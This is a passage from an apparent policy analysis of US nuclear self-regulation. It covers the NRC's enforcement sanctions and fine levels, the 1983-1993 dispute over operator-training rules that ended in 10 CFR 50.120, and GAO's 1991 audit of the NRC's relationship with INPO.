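The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care improved its members' safety record. Companies may have used the program's safety advice out of self-interest, because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, INPO could also achieve a good deal without a threat from the NRC, since it too deals mainly with accidents that its members want to avoid. One weakness of the study is its assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join the program, since managers under that pressure may also run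 their plants more carefully in general.

The program became stricter in 2005, when outside certification became mandatory. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, describes the auditors as independent firms that meet its criteria and that a national standards body monitors. Certification seems to have made little difference:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, Vidovic and colleagues found no discernible effect on emissions.
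- Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, at 1,136 facilities over the same years. They found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents, though accidents are rare enough that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

These results count against the idea that outside inspection is enough. But they are not a test of the combination King and Lenox had in mind, because an auditor who can withhold a certificate has far less power than an agency that can fine or close a plant. The law had also changed. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond regulations in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002. By then, companies outside the program had to do much of what members had promised,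 so researchers had less of a difference to find.

### Making a promise and keeping it

A threat can lead companies to make a promise without leading them to keep it. Nash observed that trade associations adopt environmental codes in industries that the public and the government regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) argue that the Bhopal disaster itself provided the "stick" for Responsible Care. Such pressure is strongest when the industry makes its promise, and the promise alone may relieve it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less harm once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Companies seem to have gained this protection even though Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution.

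In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see whether those that had committed to policing their own compliance did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

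The finding about explicit threats has two plausible explanations. Threats may weaken a company's own desire to do well, as some theorists fear. Or companies that volunteer unprompted may be the ones that already meant to comply, in which case the threat did no damage and only drew in less willing companies. The study cannot fully separate these explanations because threats and inspections were not assigned at random. Under either one, companies are less likely to keep some of the promises they make under an explicit threat, and regular inspection makes them more likely to do so.

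US utilities made their own promise under pressure after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but that pressure cannot explain why a plant manager acts on an INPO finding decades later. If the NRC is part of the reason, it must be because the manager's own plant faces the threat of NRC action.

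## The operating license and the NRC's other sanctions

The operating license gives the NRC power over each plant. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the agency can cite or fine the license holder, or change, suspend or revoke the license. Section 187 of the Act also subjects every license to later changes in the NRC's rules, so the agency can tighten the terms for the whole industry as well as for one plant.

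The procedures are in Part 2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). The *Enforcement Policy* (NRC, 2020) explains how the agency's staff choose among the sanctions. The NRC revised the policy in February 2026, but the changes it listed were mostly clarifications and new examples, and none removed a sanction (NRC, 2026).

### From a notice of violation to revocation

Most violations lead to no formal sanction. A plant must correct even a minor violation, but the NRC doesn't normally document it. Inspectors record a somewhat more serious one as a "noncited violation" and take no further action if the company complies again within a reasonable time and enters the problem in its corrective action program, the system a plant uses to track and fix its faults. The NRC has six main tools for stronger enforcement.

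| Tool | What it does | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of violation | Sets out the violation and normally requires a written reply with the reasons, the corrections and a date for full compliance | 10 CFR 2.201 |
| Civil penalty | Fines the company | Section 234 of the Act; 10 CFR 2.205 |
| Demand for information | Requires facts that the NRC needs to decide whether to issue an order | 10 CFR 2.204 |
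| Confirmatory action letter | Records steps that the company has agreed to take | An administrative tool, which the NRC can back up with an order |
| Order to modify or suspend the license | Changes what the plant must do, or stops it from operating | 10 CFR 2.202 |
| Revocation | Ends the license | Section 186 of the Act; 10 CFR 2.202 |

The NRC need not use these in order. A demand for information requires little of a company, but it serves as a warning that an order may follow. A company agrees to a confirmatory action letter voluntarily, but it knows the NRC will consider an order if the company breaks the agreement. This resembles the bargaining under threat that Segerson and Miceli modeled.

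The agency can also make a plant operator's promises binding through a "confirmatory order", usually after mediation. In July 2025 it issued one for the Quad Cities plant in Illinois over six apparent violations involving a wrongly positioned valve. The plant's operator agreed to wide-ranging corrections, and the NRC says that in return it issued no citation or fine. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 says the agency settles because mediation typically produces broader corrections than the usual process, which only restores compliance.

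A company can normally ask for a hearing before an order takes effect. The NRC can make an order effective at once if safety requires it or if the violation was willful.

The NRC can sometimes act without finding a violation. It presumes that a plant that follows its rules is safe enough, but if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, or shows that a known hazard is much more likely than previously thought, the agency can require more than its rules do.

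The NRC can also act against individuals, including by barring them from the industry. In 2024 it took 14 "escalated" actions (those above the routine level) against individuals, one of which was a ban. It normally reserves these for deliberate misconduct, although licensed reactor operators can face action for lesser breaches. The NRC is therefore unlikely to penalize a manager personally for merely neglecting an INPO finding.

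### When the NRC imposes a fine

Whether a violation can lead to a fine depends on how the NRC classifies it. The agency handles most reactor violations through the Reactor Oversight Process, which it has used since 2000 to inspect plants and grade findings by risk, from green (the least serious) through white and yellow to red. The NRC doesn't normally fine a company for a finding graded this way unless the violation had actual consequences, such as a release of radiation above the legal limit.

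Other violations go through what the NRC calls traditional enforcement. They include willful violations and those that hinder the agency's work, such as keeping false records. Staff assign each a severity level from IV (least serious) to I (most serious) and consider a fine at levels I to III.

The statutory maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation per day. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left the NRC without the inflation data it needed, according to the agency's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Under the 2020 policy, the starting penalty for a level I violation at a power reactor is the maximum rounded down to the nearest $10,000, which would be $370,000 today. Level II violations start at 80 percent of that amount and level III violations at half, or $185,000.

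Suppose a plant commits a level III violation that was not willful, and has had no escalated action in the past two years. It normally pays nothing if it corrects the problem promptly and thoroughly, and $185,000 if it doesn't. To avoid a fine, a plant with a recent escalated action must also show that it deserves credit for finding the problem itself. It pays $185,000 if it gets credit for only the discovery or only the correction, and $370,000 if it gets credit for neither. The NRC can raise or lower these amounts, but no fine for a single violation can exceed the daily maximum.

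A violation that lasts for weeks could cost far more, because the agency may treat each day as a separate violation. It can do so if the company knew of a violation of at least level III and had a clear chance to correct it, but agency staff must first consult the commissioners. The agency rarely used this power, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Clarifying Civil Penalty Process* (2011).

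### The record since 2014

From 2014 to 2024, the NRC took 12 to 38 escalated actions a year in its operating-reactor program. The 2024 report's breakdown by type lists all 18 of that year's reactor actions as notices of violation without a fine. Seven went to companies that operate reactors, and the other 11 evidently went to individuals. One of the seven concerned the Hatch plant in Georgia, where a senior technician had falsified records of radiation surveys. Lesser violations were far more common, at about 5 to 11 per reactor, depending on the region.

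The number of escalated enforcement actions against reactors rose to 23 in 2025, and the NRC again proposed no fines for reactor companies, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The NRC proposed a total of $203,400 in fines that year for all its other licensees, such as companies that use radioactive materials. It has not given up fining reactor companies, since it proposed much larger sums for them in 2020 and 2021.

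The NRC regards a high share of notices without fines as good news, because it suggests that most companies find and correct their own violations. This reasoning is only partly convincing for reactors, because the agency normally doesn't fine plants for colored findings, however they respond. The grades are better evidence. By 2024 the NRC had gone 12 years without issuing a red finding. For 2025 it placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category and the other five in the next one down, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

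Few plants have therefore come close to a severe sanction in recent years, but that would be true whether the threat of one was effective or unnecessary. *Inspections, Violations, and Penalties* (Long, Maurer and Burnham, 1992) compiles data on NRC inspections, violations and fines at 130 reactors from 1975 to 1989, which might help to distinguish the two. It asks whether a fine made a utility less likely to break the rules again, but leaves the answer to researchers who use the data.

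The NRC appears never to have revoked the license of an operating power reactor. In 2024 it issued five orders across all types of licensees and individuals, and none suspended or revoked a license. The number of reactors the agency has shut by order or kept shut is harder to determine, because the published totals for 2024 sort actions into notices, fines and orders, and because a company often shuts a troubled reactor itself, after which the NRC withholds its consent to a restart. The NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987, while Millstone in the 1990s and Davis-Besse after 2002 stayed shut until the NRC agreed to a restart.

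### Fines and the cost of an outage

Even a short shutdown costs a company far more than a typical fine. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that it costs roughly $10 million to recover a plant after a very simple scram, or emergency shutdown. Place was arguing that INPO saves its members money, so he had some reason to choose a high figure. But the largest fine for one violation on one day is less than 4% of that, so the comparison would hold even if he had overstated the cost several times over.

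A longer outage also means lost sales. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power for 30 days produces 720,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, that electricity is worth $28.8 million, or $40,000 an hour.

| Event | Cost | Equivalent in lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine for a level III violation | $185,000 | Under 5 hours |
| Maximum fine for one violation on one day | $372,240 | About 9 hours |
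| Recovery from a simple emergency shutdown (Place's figure) | About $10 million | About 10 days |
| Maximum fine for one violation, repeated daily for 30 days | About $11.2 million | About 12 days |
| 30 days offline, sales only | $28.8 million | 30 days |

At $30 per megawatt-hour, the month would still cost $21.6 million. The owner saves little during the shutdown, because most of a reactor's costs are for staff and equipment, which it must pay for either way. It may also have to pay for repairs, and for power from elsewhere if it has promised to supply customers.

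A company that sells its power on the open market bears the loss from an outage itself. In states where a commission sets electricity rates, it may let the company charge customers for some of the replacement power, which would make an outage less frightening to the company's executives.

Under the NRC's 2020 policy, a fine should not be so severe that it puts a company out of business or harms its ability to operate safely. When the agency wants to stop a plant, it uses an order. It may waive fines for violations that a company finds in its own review during a long shutdown for poor performance, provided the violations were not of the most serious kind and the restart needs the NRC's involvement. That makes sense if the shutdown is already a heavier penalty than a fine and the agency mainly wants the company to look hard for its own faults.

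A fine or notice can still hurt a company's reputation. The NRC publishes most of its enforcement actions and normally lets the public watch meetings where a company answers a serious charge. An executive might worry more about the publicity than the $185,000.

### Revocation and the power to refuse a restart

Congress gave the NRC wide grounds for revoking a license, and on paper even a fairly ordinary violation is enough. Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the agency may revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, a breach of the license, or a violation of any NRC regulation. It may also do so because of conditions that would have justified refusing the license in the first place.

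A utility has good reasons to doubt that the NRC would revoke its license for anything short of a disaster. Revocation would take a large source of electricity away from customers and destroy most of the value of the owner's investment, and any closure may bring political attack. Except in cases such as willful violations or a danger to the public, the NRC must also first give the company written notice and a chance to comply, and anyone whose interests the decision affects can request a hearing.

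If the public needs a plant whose owner has lost its license, section 188 of the Act allows the NRC to order that someone take possession of the plant and keep it running for as long as "the public convenience and necessity" requires, with just compensation for its use. The agency could thus remove a bad operator without losing the electricity. But it would have to find a competent replacement at short notice, and it would share the blame for anything that went wrong.

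The NRC can put nearly as much pressure on a company by refusing to let a closed reactor restart. The process might go as follows:

1. The plant shuts down, because of an equipment failure, the company's own decision or an NRC order.
2. The company agrees in a confirmatory action letter not to restart without the NRC's consent, or the NRC imposes that condition by order.
3. The NRC lists the problems that the company must fix, and its inspectors check the repairs and the management changes.
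4. The company pays for the work and loses sales each month until the agency is satisfied.

The company keeps its license during a shutdown, so the NRC never has to decide to close the plant for good. The owner may decide to close it if repairs become too expensive. The company can also end the shutdown sooner if it can fix its problems faster, which makes the sanction easier for the NRC to defend. Once a license has been revoked, the company no longer has that incentive to fix them.

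Refusing a restart still forces the public to get its electricity elsewhere. The NRC also needs a safety reason to keep a plant closed, and it has no restart to refuse if a plant runs well enough to stay online. Its staff must consult the commissioners before any action that requires weighing the dangers of running a plant against the dangers of closing it. In some cases, including severe weather, the NRC lets a reactor keep operating in breach of a license condition because shutting it down would not improve safety.

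None of this weakens the threat much for a plant with grave and obvious problems. The NRC already has legal power over restarts and has used it, and an outage costs enough to matter to any owner. The threat therefore meets several of the tests of a credible threat, but only for a company that thinks its plant might develop such problems.

### How these powers reach an INPO finding

The NRC cannot fine a company or suspend its license merely for falling short of INPO's standards, because an INPO finding is not a violation. For instance, if INPO's team reports that control-room supervisors rarely question one another's decisions, the company may have broken no rule. The NRC can impose sanctions if that habit later leads an operator to violate a procedure that the license requires, or if it puts the plant's safety in doubt.

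An INPO finding about safety equipment can lead more directly to an NRC sanction. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, part of the NRC's quality-assurance rules, requires companies to promptly correct conditions adverse to quality. If INPO found that a plant was neglecting the pumps that cool the reactor in an emergency, the neglect could itself break this rule. The NRC could then cite the company for failing to fix the problem, no matter who had pointed it out.

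Ignoring a warning can also increase a later penalty. When NRC staff decide whether a company deserves credit for finding a violation, they consider whether it missed earlier chances to find it, including specific notices from the NRC or the industry. A utility that disregarded an INPO notice about a faulty type of valve could lose that credit if the same valves later caused a violation. In the level III example, losing the credit could raise the fine from zero to $185,000, or from $185,000 to $370,000. A company that knew about the violation and did nothing might also face daily fines. These sums are small compared with the cost of an outage, but they give companies a legal reason to take industry warnings seriously.

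Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC may also issue a finding when a company fails to meet its own standards, even if it violated no regulation. If a plant has written an INPO standard into its procedures, an inspector may therefore be able to record a failure to follow it. The NRC could not fine the company for that alone, but a significant enough finding could lead to more inspection.

The NRC's powers give a company the strongest reason to act on INPO findings that involve equipment, procedures or conditions close to a federal limit. They give it much less reason to make improvements that would raise a plant's INPO grade from 2 to 1, since a plant with either grade may comply fully with the law. For those improvements, INPO has to rely mainly on peer pressure, insurance premiums and the companies' wish to run their plants well.

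## The documentary record on operator training, from the 1982 Act to the present rule

The NRC's power over a single plant covers only part of what INPO asks for. A rule for every plant could cover more. The best-documented case of how the industry behaved while such a rule was pending is the dispute over training plant staff, which ran from 1983 to 1993.

### An order from Congress

In October 1979 the Kemeny commission recommended accredited training institutions for reactor operators and their supervisors. An NRC task force reported that year that INPO already intended to accredit training programs, according to *Training and Qualification*, the NRC's history of its training rules. In December 1981 the Department of Energy told Congress that INPO's program could adequately prepare people for operating and supervisory jobs.

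Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut proposed Section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which covers training. Congress added it on the last day of its session, too late for a committee to examine it. The section directed the NRC to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training and qualifications within 12 months of January 7, 1983. Either had to establish "instructional requirements" for the plants' training programs. The NRC and the industry later relied on the word "guidance", while their opponents relied on the word "requirements".

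In August 1983 the National Nuclear Accrediting Board held its first formal meeting, at INPO's headquarters in Atlanta. It accredited five training programs at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the first plant to win accreditation. William Lee, INPO's first chairman, ran Duke Power, which owned Oconee, so the plant's management needed little persuading to take part.

### The draft rule of 1984

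The 12 months passed without a regulation. On February 13, 1984, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule. It did not set out how much schooling or experience each worker needed. Instead it borrowed a method from the Department of Defense called the systems approach to training, which has five steps:

1. Analyze the job to find out what a person doing it must be able to do.
2. Derive learning objectives from that analysis.
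3. Design and carry out training that meets the objectives.
4. Test whether the trainees have mastered them.
5. Evaluate and revise the training in light of how people then perform on the job.

To train a technician to calibrate pressure gauges, a utility would list the steps of a calibration, teach them, and test the technician on them. If the gauges later turned out to be wrong, the utility would change the course. Under the draft, each utility would work out its own job requirements, and the NRC would judge whether the utility's training was appropriate and effective.

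INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, asked the commissioners that month to wait until the industry could draft its own proposals. He said a rule would stop most of the industry's work on accreditation and "end the march to excellence". An official of NUMARC, a new committee representing the utilities, said a rule would "destroy industry initiative" because companies would settle for meeting the NRC's requirements. The industry accepted that the Act required the NRC to issue something, and asked for guidelines or a policy statement.

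The utilities had more to lose from the half of the draft that made the NRC the judge of their training, just as INPO was taking on that role, than from the draft's method. The method can hardly have been the main objection, since INPO's own program came to use the same five steps.

The commissioners split over how to proceed, and Victor Gilinsky, whose term was ending, objected to the decision they reached in June 1984. He accused the industry of pressing them into "a feeble approach" on how much experience the operators on each shift should have, and concluded that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members". The staff rejected the industry's argument for a policy statement and submitted a revised rule in September.

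NUMARC meanwhile promised the NRC that every plant fueled before 1985 would have ten key training programs ready for accreditation by a deadline. The main text of the NRC's history dates the promise to December 1984 and the deadline to the end of 1985, but its timeline gives December 1983 and the end of 1986. If the timeline is right, the industry made its promise before the NRC staff had submitted a draft rule. Either way, Congress had already ordered the NRC to act.

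In January 1985 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to create a National Academy for Nuclear Safety, which would train the staff of commercial plants. The bill was a threat of replacement, because a federal school would have taken over training that the utilities did themselves and that INPO was starting to oversee. The threat was weak, since a single senator's bill was unlikely to become law, and Congress never created the academy. By September INPO had set up its own National Academy for Nuclear Training. The similar name suggests that INPO had noticed the bill, though it may have planned its academy before the bill.

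### A reprieve with conditions

On March 20, 1985, the NRC published a policy statement that gave the industry most of what it wanted. The agency endorsed INPO's accreditation program and said it would write no new training rules for at least two years if the industry kept its pledge. It described the five steps as essential to acceptable training but did not require companies to follow them or seek accreditation. The bargain resembles those in Segerson and Miceli's model, with a voluntary standard in place of a rule that the regulator could still write.

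INPO's program covered ten kinds of job, from control room operators to chemistry technicians. In May 1985 the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania had ten accredited programs. By about February 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programs at 31 sites, up from five at one site two and a half years earlier. The average was about four programs per site, so most of the participating plants still had many programs to get accredited. The pledge required programs to be ready for accreditation, so a utility could keep it while its programs waited for a decision.

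The commissioners were impressed by this progress but worried about the programs that INPO had yet to accredit. Zack Pate, Wilkinson's successor, committed INPO to tight deadlines. He said that INPO would publicly identify the utilities that missed them, and that those utilities would "suffer considerable public embarrassment". This was a large concession, because INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. A public list would also have shown the NRC which plants to inspect.

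Between March 1985 and March 1987, NRC staff checked INPO's results by accompanying accreditation teams, watching the accrediting board at work and auditing training at eight utilities with accredited programs. They concluded that the industry was making progress. In November 1988 the NRC declared the program effective and reissued its policy statement with minor changes, one of which ended the discretion in inspection and enforcement that the agency had allowed on training matters since 1985.

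### Public Citizen v. NRC

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned the NRC in 1986 to issue binding training rules, and sued while the petition was pending. The NRC denied the petition. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington, in an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams, dismissed the suit because it had come too late to challenge the 1985 statement and too early to challenge the denial. The group sued again within 60 days of the 1988 statement.

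Public Citizen won this time. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Patricia Wald (1990) held for a three-judge panel that Congress had ordered mandatory requirements. She found one phrase in Section 306, "regulatory guidance," ambiguous because it could mean either advice or binding instruction. Another, "establish ... instructional requirements," was clear because Congress had used similar words in many other laws that were plainly mandatory, such as one telling the secretary of labor to establish requirements for firefighting equipment in coal mines. Wald held that courts must read an ambiguous term in light of a clear one, so the guidance also had to be mandatory. Senator Weicker's call for "firm regulations" supported the same reading.

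The NRC also argued that its policy statement already worked as a requirement. It told the court that utilities had to follow the guidelines, or be ready to justify themselves or face enforcement. Here the regulator itself described a government threat behind a voluntary program, though it had reason to make the threat sound strong because its case depended on it.

The NRC's lawyer then conceded that the agency could not punish a company merely for ignoring the statement, and would have to prove that the plant was unsafe under the law and existing regulations. Wald wrote that the statement therefore added nothing to the agency's enforcement powers, and that to call compliance with it a requirement was to "mock the word". From 1985 to 1993, then, INPO's accreditation had little direct legal force, but a utility that ignored it risked closer scrutiny from the NRC and a share of the blame if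 the agency decided to write a rule after all.

The NRC and NUMARC also made Wilkinson's argument that mandatory requirements would make plants less safe by stifling self-regulation, because companies would treat the federal minimum as a maximum. Wald did not decide whether this was true. She wrote that Congress had chosen the means, and that anyone who disliked them should take the matter to Congress.

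In a statement that three other judges joined, Judge Williams argued that the panel had misread the law by giving no effect to its words about regulatory guidance. He still agreed that the full court should not rehear the case, because the statute seemed to be unique and he expected that the NRC could devise "regulations" that kept most of the flexibility it wanted.

NUMARC asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government sided with NUMARC. In its brief, *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc. v. Public Citizen* (1990), the Justice Department called INPO's program "highly effective" and said that the NRC considered binding rules unnecessary. But the government had not filed its own petition, because the NRC expected to take up Williams's suggestion. The Court declined the case that November.

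The litigation complicates the idea that the NRC was keeping a rule in reserve, because the agency fought in court to avoid writing one. After 1988 the prospect of a rule came mainly from Public Citizen and the judges. Better training could not reduce that prospect, since the court had to decide what Congress had ordered, not how well INPO's program worked. The threat after 1988 therefore fails the fifth test of a credible threat, that obeying the private body makes government action less likely.

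### The rule of 1993

In April 1991, NRC staff wrote their first draft after the decision. The commissioners unanimously rejected it as "highly prescriptive" and said it might disrupt training programs that were working well. They told the staff to require the systems approach and to cover the same jobs as the industry's accreditation program. INPO's academy helped by putting its accreditation criteria into a single document and letting the NRC make it public.

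The NRC published the final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, in April 1993, more than nine years after the Act's deadline. Bahadur (1993) distributed the text and the agency's explanation in *Implementation of Commission Action*. Every company that holds or applies for a license to operate a nuclear plant must establish, maintain, review and revise training programs based on the five steps. It must also keep records that NRC inspectors can check. The rule covers nine kinds of job, including shift supervisors, maintenance workers and radiation protection technicians. Control room operators, who need individual NRC licenses, remain under separate rules in 10 CFR Part 55. Those rules also accept training based on the systems approach, and by 1993 nearly all programs for licensed operators used it.

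The rule does not require INPO accreditation, but the NRC's explanation made accreditation the easy way to comply. The agency would accept continued accreditation as showing compliance if the company also implemented the accredited program effectively. A company without accreditation would have to show the NRC that its training followed the five steps, and the NRC would inspect it.

| | Policy statements of 1985 and 1988 | 10 CFR 50.120 |
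|---|---|---|
| The five training steps | Essential in the NRC's view, but not binding | Binding |
| INPO accreditation | Encouraged | Optional, but acceptable as a way to comply |
| What the NRC needs in order to act on poor training | Proof that the plant is unsafe under other law | A violation of the training rule |

Most commenters on the proposed rule, nearly all from the industry, thought it unnecessary but accepted it because of the court's decision. One asked the NRC to try again to overturn the ruling, citing a January 1992 presidential directive against needless regulation. Others wanted the rule to stay close to what they already did. They asked the NRC to treat accreditation as full compliance and to stop its inspectors from adding demands as their expectations rose.

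The NRC largely accepted INPO's accreditation system. It expected no change to accredited programs and no extra cost for plants that had them, and it renamed one of the job categories to match INPO's label. But by insisting on effective implementation, it kept the right to fault a program the accrediting board had approved.

### What the NRC still checks

The NRC's arrangement with INPO on training is a fairly clear case of delegation. When the rule took effect, the NRC planned to keep some control. It would nominate people from outside its own staff to the accrediting board, where they would have full votes. Its staff would attend selected board meetings, observe some of the accreditation teams' visits and review changes to INPO's criteria.

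The NRC can also inspect a plant's training itself, but does so only when it has a reason. During the rulemaking, the commissioners asked whether a different approach would give a more balanced view, and the staff answered that they saw no need for routine training inspections. Instead, they check event reports, operators' examination results and the observations of the inspectors stationed at each plant for signs that poor training is causing mistakes. Depending on what they find, they can deal with an immediate safety problem, re-examine the operators, or inspect some or all of the training programs.

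The board measures plants' training programs against a standard of excellence, so it can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation even if the plant has not broken a rule. The NRC's undated history describes what happens after either step.

After a plant is put on probation, NRC inspectors read INPO's accreditation report on site and discuss it with the company and with NRC headquarters. If the problems affect neither safety nor compliance, the agency may do nothing more. If they affect safety, it may ask the company to justify keeping the plant running, re-examine the operators, inspect the training or call in the company's managers. When the agency wants a training inspection for some other reason, such as a decline in workers' performance, it normally waits until the probation is over, which gives the plant time to satisfy the accrediting board first.

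The NRC responds more firmly when the board withdraws accreditation. The company has to report the circumstances. If the systems approach has broken down or safety is at stake, the NRC inspects the plant immediately and may issue a confirmatory action letter or an order. Even then, it may take no further action if it finds that the plant still complies with the rules.

The public learns little of this. The inspector's monthly report describes any safety problems found in the review but leaves out whether the program is accredited or on probation. These procedures include nothing like Pate's threat of public embarrassment.

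Training nonetheless has a closer link to federal power than the rest of INPO's work. The NRC need not act on a poor grade in a plant evaluation, but putting a training program's accreditation on probation always leads to at least a review. A company that loses accreditation also loses its simplest way to show that it complies with a binding rule. A training manager therefore has good reason to believe that satisfying the board will keep NRC inspectors away.

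### Threat or head start

The threat of a rule may have produced the industry's training effort, or it may only have coincided with work INPO was doing anyway.

INPO planned to accredit training programs in 1979, more than three years before Section 306 became law, and the board approved its first programs six months before the NRC staff's first draft. Section 306 therefore cannot explain why accreditation exists. But the utilities made these plans while the NRC was preparing new requirements after Three Mile Island, so the early start does not show that they acted without a threat of regulation.

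The threat of regulation explains other features of the record better. The industry made its pledge on the ten programs to the NRC, with a deadline, and the agency held off on a rule explicitly in exchange for the industry keeping that pledge. Pate set INPO's tight deadlines when the commissioners were worrying about the remaining programs, and he offered to give up some of INPO's secrecy to enforce them. INPO would have had less need to do any of this if its only aim had been to help willing members train their staff. Those members could have gone first, as Duke did, while the others took their time. But a rule would have applied to all of them, so the willing members had a reason to hurry the rest.

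The threat therefore probably did more to spread and speed up accreditation across the industry than to create it. The numbers fit this account but cannot prove it. New initiatives usually grow slowly at first and then faster, so the number of accredited programs could have risen from 5 to 131 without any pressure. The NRC's history gives no total for the start of 1985, so it does not show how much of the growth came before the NRC's offer.

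The threat of regulation does not easily explain the years after 1988. The NRC had declared the program a success and was resisting a rule in court, and in Glachant's model companies start to break their promises at that point. The utilities evidently kept theirs, because every licensee had accredited programs by the time of the final rule. Public Citizen's lawsuit may have kept some pressure on them, and utilities with badly trained operators still had to worry about NRC inspectors. The utilities may also have come to value the training, or seen little to gain from dropping courses and instructors they already had in place.

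### Whether a rule destroyed initiative

Accreditation continued after the rule came, although Wilkinson had predicted in 1984 that a rule would halt it, and it has remained the normal way to meet the NRC's requirements. While the NRC was finishing its work on the rule, the industry was introducing a new accredited program for engineering support staff, due by the end of 1993. The industry was evidently still willing to improve its own training with a binding rule approaching.

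This disproves the broad form of the warning, that any binding rule would end the industry's efforts. It is much weaker evidence against what Wilkinson said about the particular rule he was discussing. In 1984 the board had barely begun its work, and utilities facing an NRC review of their training might well have seen little point in also preparing for an INPO review. By 1993 every plant had accredited programs, and the commissioners had ordered a rule that would accommodate them. They had rejected the more prescriptive 1991 draft, so nobody knows what effect it would have had.

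The industry's other prediction, that companies would aim only for the federal minimum, is harder to check because accreditation could survive even if the training behind it became routine. The NRC addressed this danger by saying that companies should not treat the five steps like a cookbook and that it did not mean to discourage them from doing more. Its rule also set no fixed list of lessons or hours to which a company could cut its training. The agency forecast that nothing would change, but testing that forecast would require comparing workers' performance before and after 1993, and even then it would be difficult to separate the rule's effect from other improvements at the plants.

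The industry also had an interest in the argument, because a policy statement left it in control. It made the same argument against the staff's draft in 1984, before the appeals court in 1990 and, more mildly, in its 1992 comments on the proposed rule. The experience of 1993 suggests that the design of a rule matters more than whether it is binding. If a regulator makes a private body's standard one way to comply with the law, companies have a reason to keep supporting that body.

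### The proposed changes of 2026

In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations for existing and new plants, as part of the changes that Executive Order 14300 requires. The proposal would add flexibility to the licensing of control room staff, which falls under Part 55, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The NRC's February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), had already listed Part 55 for revision in what appears to be the same rule, which they described as covering licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight.

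The NRC's list of main changes, as gHale reports it, does not mention 10 CFR 50.120 or accreditation. Such a list could omit a smaller amendment, so the training rule could still change. Another item would change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants, which could make a future industry-wide rule easier or harder to adopt.

The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC completed a different rule on the use of test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that this was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations to become final under the order. Until the overhaul takes effect, the 1993 training rule and the present Part 55 remain in force.

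## What auditors, officials and plant managers have reported

The training dispute shows how utilities behaved while a federal rule was pending, but not why a manager acts on an ordinary INPO finding. Some people who studied, audited or worked in the two organizations have described how those organizations influence plants. Most of these people had a stake in how the relationship looked, and few were running a plant when they spoke.

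### Who gets the credit

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth study of INPO, emphasizes the companies' role. Rees calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation" and presents INPO as a major force behind the improvement in safety after Three Mile Island. The book has chapters on the industry's shared morality, pressure among its members and learning from experience. But Rees also coined the phrase "regulatory gorilla in the closet" for the NRC. Peer pressure and the threat of regulation are compatible, since utilities may press each other harder when they know a regulator could step in.

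In the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO states that its authority came from the utilities, and it does not list fear of the NRC among the reasons for its success. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, also mentions an "ultimatum" on mandatory membership, and his slides present the regulator as a partner that shares some of the work.

According to slides from a 2011 talk at CSIS, a Washington policy institute, some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed INPO and responded by giving it more authority. The NRC was busy writing new requirements in those years, so a strong federal threat evidently did not make every utility accept INPO. The threat may still have been one reason the executives strengthened INPO.

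### The 1991 audit

In May 1990 two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO to find out whether the NRC was substituting INPO's work for its own. Auditors read INPO documents in the NRC's files and interviewed officials at both organizations, so their report, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), is good evidence of how the NRC handled INPO's findings. It is weak evidence of what utility managers feared, because it mentions no interviews with them.

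The auditors found no sign that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, and the NRC did not routinely base regulatory action or licensing decisions on them. NRC staff said they would use an INPO report in "rare instances", but could not name one. They described INPO's findings as very general, and said that the inspectors stationed at each plant already knew about any significant safety problem.

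If the NRC staff were right, the agency learned little from a bad INPO report. A utility would then have had reason to fix a serious problem whether or not INPO reported it, because federal inspectors were likely to find it anyway. But the staff had an interest in playing down INPO's reports, because Congress was asking whether the agency relied on them too heavily.

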